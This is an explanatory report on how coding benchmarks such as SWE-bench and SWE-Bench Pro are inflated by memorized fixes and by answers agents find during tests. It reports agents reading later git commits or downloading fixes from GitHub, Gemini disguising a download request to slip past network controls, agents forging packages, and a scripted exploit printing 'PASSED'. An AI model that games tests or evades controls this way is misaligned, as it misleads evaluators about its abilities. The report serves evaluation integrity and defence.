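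If no part of a benchmark was held back, someone has to write a second version later and show that it matches the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers.

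Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

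Some models still did up to 8% worse on them, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave the text of the GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorization. But the Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though they had trained on a few GSM8K problems. Another model had a large gap without giving the text an especially high probability, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar material. Braun likewise notes that a gap doesn't show whether a model remembers the problems or has adapted to their format.

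A twin also loses its value once it is public. GSM1k was promised for release by June 2025 at the latest, and its test problems are now on Scale AI's public dataset page, *gsm1k*. If a newer model has trained on both sets, equal scores no longer show that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

For coding benchmarks, a twin works best with newly written tasks. If the tasks are adapted from existing repositories, the fixes for both parts are already public. Comparing the parts could then show whether a model had benefited from the published benchmark files, but not whether it had learned fixes from the original repositories.

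Newly written tasks avoid this problem but take a lot of work. For a model that solves half of its tasks, each part would need nearly 770 tasks before a gap of five points clearly exceeded chance. FrontierCode needed 40 hours per task, and at that rate the twin alone would take about 30,000 hours. SchrodingerRepo takes far less work because it reuses existing tasks. It also compares each task with an altered version of the same task, so differences in difficulty between bugs don't affect the comparison.

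## Answers an agent can find during the test

An agent can also pass a task by finding the fix, rather than remembering it or working it out. The fix may be in the project's recorded history, in a leftover copy of the code or on a website. This is run-time leakage. The answer is in the agent's surroundings, where any model that looks in the right place can use it, whereas a contaminated model has the answer stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

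CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so choosing tasks from after the training cutoff doesn't prevent it. Even perfect filtering of training data with canary strings doesn't prevent it, since the model can still open a file containing the answer during the test. Testers could make a search tool hide web pages that contain a canary, but the fix in Astropy's repository doesn't contain one.

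### How the fix gets into the test environment

Testers usually run each task in a container, an isolated software environment with its own copy of the project. For the Astropy bug, they would reset the files to the version just before the fix. But Git, the program that records the project's changes, keeps the commits in a hidden folder, and resetting the files doesn't delete later commits, including the fix. An agent can list all the commits with `git log --all` and display the fix with `git show`.

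SWE-bench's official containers had this flaw before anyone reported it in SWE-Bench Pro. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), newer SWE-bench containers correct it. The flaw also affects training, because a model trained in faulty containers is rewarded for looking up later commits and may make a habit of it. CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified records in 2025 and found that Claude Opus 4 had read later commits in some runs, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

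Deleting the history may not be enough. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, one agent copied missing code from a folder of build files, and another took it from a second copy of the source code. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reports that the first release of CL-Bench, a benchmark that includes repository tasks, mistakenly left later commits in the agent's workspace and added the hidden tests before the agent started.

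The issue text can contain the fix too, as it did for the two Django tasks about usernames and logins. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check that found a leaked solution in 32.67% of one agent's successes on SWE-bench. Cleaning the container doesn't help with these tasks, because the agent is supposed to read the issue.

### Later commits in SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve found in 2026 that some SWE-Bench Pro containers still held the later fix in their repository history. It had an AI judge review a sample of agents' runs, and the judge labeled 38 passes as improper. In 33 of those, the agent had used the history. Some model families did this, and others, including GPT-5.4, did not.

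Some of these labels could be wrong, since an AI judge has to tell a harmless look at an old commit from a look at the fix. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a similar judge whose instructions list this confusion as the most common source of false alarms. The labels also don't show how many of the 33 tasks the agents would have solved without the history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They ran 17 models on all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, both in the original containers and in containers with every later commit removed. The project files were identical in both, and the agents had no internet access. The pass rates for the original containers are averages of five runs.

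| Model | Original containers | Cleaned containers | Fall, in points | Rank among the 17, original and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | 3 and 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4 and 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 9 and 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 1 and 2 |
| The other 13 models | 44.3–58.6% | 44.1–57.5% | −0.6 to 1.7 | |

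Each pass rate has a margin of about 1.6 points, so a fall of less than roughly 2.3 points could be due to chance. Only the four models in the table had larger falls. The paper's introduction reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, but the appendix shows twice that for Qwen3-Coder Next.

Gupta and colleagues also counted passing runs where the agent had displayed the exact commit that contains the fix. These made up 5.3% of all runs for GPT-5.4, 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count misses runs where the agent saw the fix through other commands, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell by more than 4.7 points. GPT-5.4's fell by less than 5.3 points, probably because it could solve some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

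GPT-5.4 therefore did look up fixes, although Datacurve's judge had not detected this, and it did so more often than any Claude model in the study. A difference between model families in one sample may come from the agent program, the instructions or chance.

An agent's instructions can greatly affect its score. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to check a file's history before editing it and to search all commits for names in the task description. In the original containers, this raised Qwen3.6 27B's pass rate from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the instruction, the model had scored 49.7% in the cleaned containers. The researchers report no runs with the instruction in cleaned containers, so part of the gain may come from older commits, which can legitimately help an agent understand the code.

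The leak also makes it harder to judge agent programs. Gupta and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-Coder Next among the models that scored higher with their agent program than in the developers' published results (53.4% and 44.3%). In the cleaned containers, both models scored below those results.

### Fixes on the internet

An agent with internet access can download the fix from GitHub, so it doesn't need the local history. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 312 of 439 trials, compared with 4 of 445 for agents running Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the scored trials in which they had downloaded the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The comparison isn't controlled, since the agents may have looked up fixes more often for certain tasks. The researchers discarded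 all pass rates from the runs with internet access.

Dan and colleagues have better evidence from SWE-Bench Pro, because they tested the same tasks again. One leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Agents' results vary between runs, so the model might have failed some of the other 114 anyway. But Dan and colleagues also cite a separate revision of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, an imbalance that chance alone would not produce.

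*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark on the logic of computer games, made a similar comparison across five combinations of model and settings. With internet access, four of them retrieved the original source code and scored higher than they did offline.

An agent can't find the reference solution to a newly written task in the original project's later commits. But an agent with internet access could still find the solution if the benchmark's makers have published it, as Datacurve has for DeepSWE.

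### Isolating the test

To address leaks in the history, testers can leave later commits out of the container. Epoch AI deletes all history from after the original issue, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page about how it runs the benchmark of that name. The agent can still read older commits, as a programmer would. Other testers create a new repository with the starting version as its only commit. This is easier to check, but it removes information that the agent would have in real work.

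*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a repair of this kind. CAIS gives the agent a repository with one commit, but moves the real history to another folder in the same container and restores it for grading. An agent that searched the whole disk might still find the history. CAIS also blocks five GitHub addresses, but other sources remain open. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 using a package installer to download the latest version of a library and reading the corrected code there.

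CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. Dan and colleagues let the agent's environment contact only the model. In one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model, and the network controls blocked it. These restrictions don't suit benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks require internet access. For those tasks, testers can only limit which sites the agent can reach or check afterward what it did.

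Telling an agent not to look up answers is less reliable than blocking its access to them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* first put the offline rule in the prompt, then enforced it through the network. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared Git folder, and its instructions had not explicitly forbidden this. The remedy was to give each run a separate repository with a single commit.

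Testers should also grade the solution in a separate environment, where they add only the agent's patch and the hidden tests to a clean copy of the project. This keeps the tests out of the agent's reach and discards any changes it made outside the patch. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, an agent could replace the program that runs Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full credit without editing the project. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent, but real agents also tampered with the environment. Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling sometimes forged a software package when they couldn't download it. Their solutions passed in the agent's container but failed in a clean one.

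Reviewing transcripts can reveal leaks that the testers didn't anticipate. CAISI uses several AI reviewers, gives them the intended solution for comparison, and has people check the cases they flag. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers miss. CAISI says its tool may still have missed some cases.

### Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro

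For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues removed the later history, limited network access, moved the final grading to a clean container and added checks of patches and transcripts. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% under these conditions, so it doesn't need to find the fixes during the test. The result doesn't show how much leakage had raised earlier scores, because the researchers also repaired many faulty tasks at the same time.

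CAIS warns that the official SWE-Bench Pro containers for Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks, may still have the flaw. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found leaks through history or web search in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used. Laguna's developers corrected the containers for their own tests and sent the corrections to the benchmarks' makers. Gupta and colleagues recommend either comparing only SWE-Bench Pro scores from cleaned containers or reporting how often the agents saw the fix.

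### Cheating or ordinary engineering

Programmers often read a project's history, and a manager could reasonably give an agent the same instruction that Gupta and colleagues gave the Qwen models. If someone has already fixed a bug, applying that fix is usually better than writing a new one. An agent that does this in a test may not have broken any rule it was given. Gemini's disguised request is harder to defend as ordinary engineering, since an agent with permission to download something has no need to disguise the request.

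CAISI argues that the validity of the measurement depends on whether the agent solved the task in a way the evaluator meant to allow, regardless of the model's intent. A SWE-bench task is supposed to represent a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and an agent facing such a bug would have no later commit to read. An agent that passes by copying the fix has shown that it can find and apply an existing solution. That ability is useful, but a developer can't infer from it how the agent will handle a new bug.

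It also makes comparisons unfair to models that don't look for the fix. In the original SWE-Bench Pro containers, Qwen3-Coder Next scored three points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely opened the fix. In the cleaned containers, it scored ten points lower.

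## How much memory raises coding scores

Testers can measure how much agents gain from looking up fixes by running the same model with and without access to them. They can't switch off a model's memory in the same way. In theory, they could still estimate its effect by dividing a benchmark into tasks the model saw in training and tasks it didn't:

score = c × pass rate on seen tasks + (1 − c) × pass rate on unseen tasks

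If a model has seen 30% of a test's tasks and passes 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, its score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. If the two groups are equally hard, the model would have scored 60% without memory, so memory added 9 points.

Often the groups are not equally hard. A two-line fix is easier to write than a long one, and easier to memorize. A clear report of a common bug may end up on more websites than a report of an obscure one. In both cases, the model would have done better on the seen tasks even without having seen them. But a difficult bug can attract more discussion than an easy one, which would make the seen tasks harder. The table shows how much this difference in difficulty matters in the same example.

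| Pass rate on the seen tasks if the model had not seen them | Score without memory | Added by memory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 12 points |
| 60% | 60% | 9 points |
| 75% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 69% | None |

Testers don't know the values in the first column. A developer could find them by training a second copy of the model without the seen tasks, but that would be far too expensive for a leading model.

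The formula also needs a reasonably large group of unseen tasks. A model trained on current copies of all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects has seen almost every fix, so there are almost no unseen tasks to compare against. Even then, a model that would pass 90% of the tasks without memory can gain at most 10 percentage points from it.

### Tests that require unstated details

Memory helps most when the tests require something the model has no other way of knowing. OpenAI found many such tests when it examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, about 82, had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they checked for features that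 the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower.

One of the faulty tasks involves a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for the tool to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a function accepts. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution without a function of that name fails immediately, however well it works. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In both cases, a model that has memorized the merged code has the missing information.

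OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. Its example is a Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't mention. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them. It also didn't report whether models with earlier training cutoffs could solve the same tasks, which would have helped to separate memory from skill.

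Some of the 31 may have been good guesses. The test that imports `get_annotation` also imports `get_visibility` from the same file, so a model could infer the right name from the project's naming conventions.

OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, so it stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page.

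### How common such tests are

OpenAI's audit covered only difficult tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, then decided whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail the tests. A task was flagged only if both models thought this was possible. On 206 tasks that had been classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

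The two models flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The Pro figure is close to OpenAI's estimate. One flagged task is to fix a Django date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify a return value.

The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks but 31% of the flagged ones. That 31% is about 36 tasks, or 7 points of the total score. If the flags are roughly right, memory of unstated details can't have added much more than 7 points to the average top score. The real figure is probably lower, since agents can also guess a detail or infer it from the surrounding code. On four tasks that human reviewers had approved but the two models flagged, nearly all the top submissions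 made the choice the tests required. This estimate leaves out any help from memory on the unflagged tasks.

Strict tests also make agents look worse than they are. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the new behavior. Of these, 61% now passed. Counting them as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to the score of each of the 30 submissions, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because a looser test also lets some wrong solutions through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed now passed.

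The same tests can therefore reward one model's memory and fail another model that is just as capable. Suppose two models can both make the class diagrams show type hints, but only the first remembers the name `get_annotation`, so it passes and the second fails. Memory makes the first model's score more accurate, because its fix does work, but makes the comparison between the two less fair.

Aggarwal and Hu calculate that 28 of the 30 submissions would change places if the regraded solutions counted, but small changes in score are enough to reorder the ranking. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top ten systems all solve the same 285 tasks, and none of the 29 pairs of neighbors in the top 30 differ by more than chance could explain. With scores this close, recalling a few fixes can move a model up several places.

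### What the missing details are worth

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measured how much such details help by giving three models different hints on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The researchers selected tasks in which the tests and the solution depend on the same newly introduced names. The fullest hint in the table gives each name, what kind of thing it refers to, the file it belongs in and how other code should call it. None of the hints explains how to write the solution.

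| Model | No hints | Names only | Names, locations and how to call them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

A model that remembered the same details from training should gain about as much as one that reads them in the prompt. For GPT-5.6 Luna, that would mean solving 12 more of the 68 tasks. Giving it only the names the developers used didn't help, so remembering only those names may not help much either.

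These gains are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per hint. GPT-5.6 Luna fell back to 57.4% when the researchers added descriptions of what each piece of code should do, even though the longer hint included everything in the best one. Either the extra text confused the model or the results vary a lot from run to run. The 68 tasks are also unusually sensitive to names, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. SWE-Bench Pro's usual instructions already supply many of these details.

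Newly written tasks can have the same problem. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts (25.7%) leave out something important. One prompt, for changes to a scrolling text window, introduces a flag called `is_following_end` without defining it. Only models built after Datacurve released the benchmark could have memorized the answer.

### Leaked and clean tasks compared

Researchers who have a model's training data can look up which tasks it contains and apply the formula directly. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) did this for StarCoder, an early family of open coding models. They used software to check 83 benchmarks against the training data, comparing about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts. Experienced developers then reviewed the likely matches by hand.

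On average, only 4.8% of the tasks in Python benchmarks had leaked into the training data, compared with 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. But all of QuixBugs, a set of small faulty programs, had leaked, as had 10.8% of APPS, a collection of programming problems, and 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. StarCoder-7B's pass rate on APPS was 4.9 times as high on the leaked tasks as on the others.

With c at 0.108, the formula gives an overall APPS score 1.42 times as high as the score on clean tasks (0.108 × 4.9 + 0.892). If a hypothetical weak model passed 5% of the clean tasks, its published score would be about 7.1%, so a 4.9-fold ratio on the leaked tasks would add only about two percentage points. A model that passes 60% of the clean tasks can't reach that ratio, because even a perfect memory of the leaked tasks could raise its pass rate on them by a factor of only 1.67. The StarCoder result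 is an early demonstration that leaks matter, but it doesn't show how large the effect is today.

The low averages are not very reassuring either. Zhou and colleagues looked for near-copies of the benchmark's own text and code, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues found 79% when they searched a newer collection for project files containing the fixes. These differences in method and data are probably the main reason the two figures are so far apart.

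*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites another early comparison, a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. The study found a gap in scores of 32% to 62.5% between the tasks most similar to a model's training data and those least similar to it. A serious problem with this comparison is that the two groups may not be equally difficult. A short Python exercise that resembles thousands of others is likely to be easy, whether or not the benchmark leaked.

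### Exposure without an advantage

A model may also gain nothing from having a solution in its training data. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues this about a benchmark in which an agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The original programs are public, so a model may have trained on their code. But the agent has to get from the program's behavior back to the code, and Vetto doubts that having seen the code makes this possible. It compares the problem to the "Reversal Curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B.

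Vetto has an interest in this argument because its own tasks come from public repositories. The argument is also weaker for SWE-bench, where the prompt is the text of the original issue. GitHub often links that issue to the pull request that resolved it, so the model may have learned to go from the issue to the fix, as the test requires. Gemini produced one Django fix without being given the issue.

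*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) provides slight evidence that memory didn't cause one difference in scores. (The "recall" in the title refers to finding the right files, not to memory.) Adkins and Trapaidze gave models 12 snippets of code from a project and no way to search for more. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39.2% of SWE-bench Verified when the snippets came from about 12 files, and 46.8% when they came from about five.

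The second selection included more of the lines that the original fix changed, which might have helped the model recall the fix. If so, the gain should be largest for the most popular projects, since their code appears in more places. Adkins and Trapaidze found almost no link between the gain and a repository's GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity (the correlation was about +0.12). Astropy, with about 4,000 stars, gained 9 points, and scikit-learn, with about 60,000, gained 10.

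The check is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. All of the projects are popular enough to be in any large collection of code, and with only 12 of them, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and +0.65. Memory could also have raised the score equally for both selections, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The result is therefore little help in estimating how much memory contributes to the score itself.

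### Why a lower score elsewhere doesn't measure contamination

People who can't see a model's training data often compare its scores across benchmarks. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) had two Claude models find the files that needed changing, giving them very little beyond the issue. The models did about three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on two other benchmarks. The researchers argue that, with so little context, a gap like this suggests that the tasks themselves leaked into the training data, not just that the models know popular projects.

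This comparison uses the formula with one benchmark as the seen tasks and another as the unseen tasks, so it also depends on the two being equally hard. Leaked tasks may well explain part of the threefold difference, but SWE-bench Verified is easier even for a model that has seen none of the tasks, because its issues are clearer and Django's file names are predictable. Liang and colleagues' experiment on naming the faulty file has the same weakness.

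Differences in grading can also produce large gaps in scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, then added tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks and lowered the scores of the top five agents by 14.56 points on average. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, by contrast, would raise scores by up to 12 points. In both cases, the tasks, the agents' solutions and whatever the models remembered stayed the same. A 15-point gap between a benchmark with lenient tests and one with strict tests may therefore have nothing to do with contamination.

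Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing each task with a disguised version of itself. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points on the disguised versions, which is probably the best available indication of how much familiarity raises scores on SWE-bench Verified, though the drop reflects knowledge of the project as well as memory of the fix.

### Scores without the suspicious tasks

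Some developers now check their own results for memorization. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that its screens for memorization had flagged some SWE-bench problems. It added that without those problems "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds", according to a footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, almost 11 points above Opus 4.6's 53.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

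The blog post's objection is that Anthropic published a score of 64.3% that included the problems it had flagged, without saying which problems those were or what the score would be without them. This matters because the margin between two scores can hold even if both are inflated.

| | Flagged tasks passed | Other tasks passed | Published score | Score without flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
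| Older model | 15 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 55% | 50% |
| Newer model | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 66% | 60% |

The margin hardly changes, from 11 points to 10, but the published scores are 5 and 6 points higher than the adjusted ones. Anthropic's footnote is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't help compare Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, because Anthropic's screen doesn't measure what OpenAI's model has memorized.

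An adjusted score can be wrong. A screen that looks for solutions closely matching the gold patch will also flag short, easy fixes that any good programmer would write the same way. Suppose a model with no memory of the tasks passes 60 out of 100, and the screen wrongly flags ten of those passes. Removing those ten tasks leaves a score of 50 out of 90, or 55.6%, which is more than four points too low. Developers who publish an adjusted score should explain how the screen works and how often it wrongly flags a solution.

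Ganhotra wants this kind of disclosure to become standard and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the testers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The developer would also report a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

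Current practice falls well short of this. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported a SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5, despite adding an asterisk and a remark that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders couldn't recalculate the scores. Companies also report results on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to private benchmarks.

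The main benefit of an audit trail is that other people could redo the calculation with their own assumptions, for example by leaving out every task whose tests require unstated details. It wouldn't measure how much a model remembers. The second score is probably the most valuable part, because a developer who has already screened the tasks can report it with almost no extra work. Publishing verdicts on individual tasks is harder for a benchmark with a held-out set, since detailed explanations could reveal the private tests.

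### Contamination or competence

Before developers can remove the effect of memory from a score, they have to decide whether memory includes familiarity with a project as well as remembered fixes.

People who consider this familiarity a form of competence can point out that much professional programming relies on public libraries. It is also hard to say where legitimate knowledge would end, since employers expect a Python programmer to know the standard library, a data analyst to know pandas and a web developer to know Django. Unlike a memorized fix, knowledge of a project also helps with bugs that nobody has solved yet. And a test that hides familiar names puts the model in a situation its users will rarely face.

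The argument for calling it contamination is based on how people use the scores. Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The team may work on private code that no model has trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model solves 80% of bugs in famous projects and 50% in private code, while another solves 72% and 60%. A director who relied on the leaderboard would choose the first model, even though the second is better on private code. Nearly half of the tasks come from one framework, Django, so a developer could also raise its model's score by training more heavily on Django, without improving the model's work on anything else.

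Both arguments are sound, and which is stronger depends on what the score is meant to measure. When SWE-bench Verified is used to measure general programming ability, the second is stronger, because hardly anyone's work consists of bugs from the same 12 projects in the same proportions.

Testers could avoid much of the dispute by reporting three pass rates: one for the benchmark's old bugs, one for new bugs in the same projects and one for new bugs in private code. If a model scored 80%, 72% and 60% on equally hard tasks, remembering the fixes would account for 8 points and knowing the projects for 12. Django's developers could then use the second figure and the engineering director could use the third.

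The second set would be fairly easy to collect because these projects fix new bugs all the time, but testers would have to replace the tasks for each new generation of models. Private code is much harder to get, and Specific Labs' ten tasks are far too few to detect a 12-point difference.
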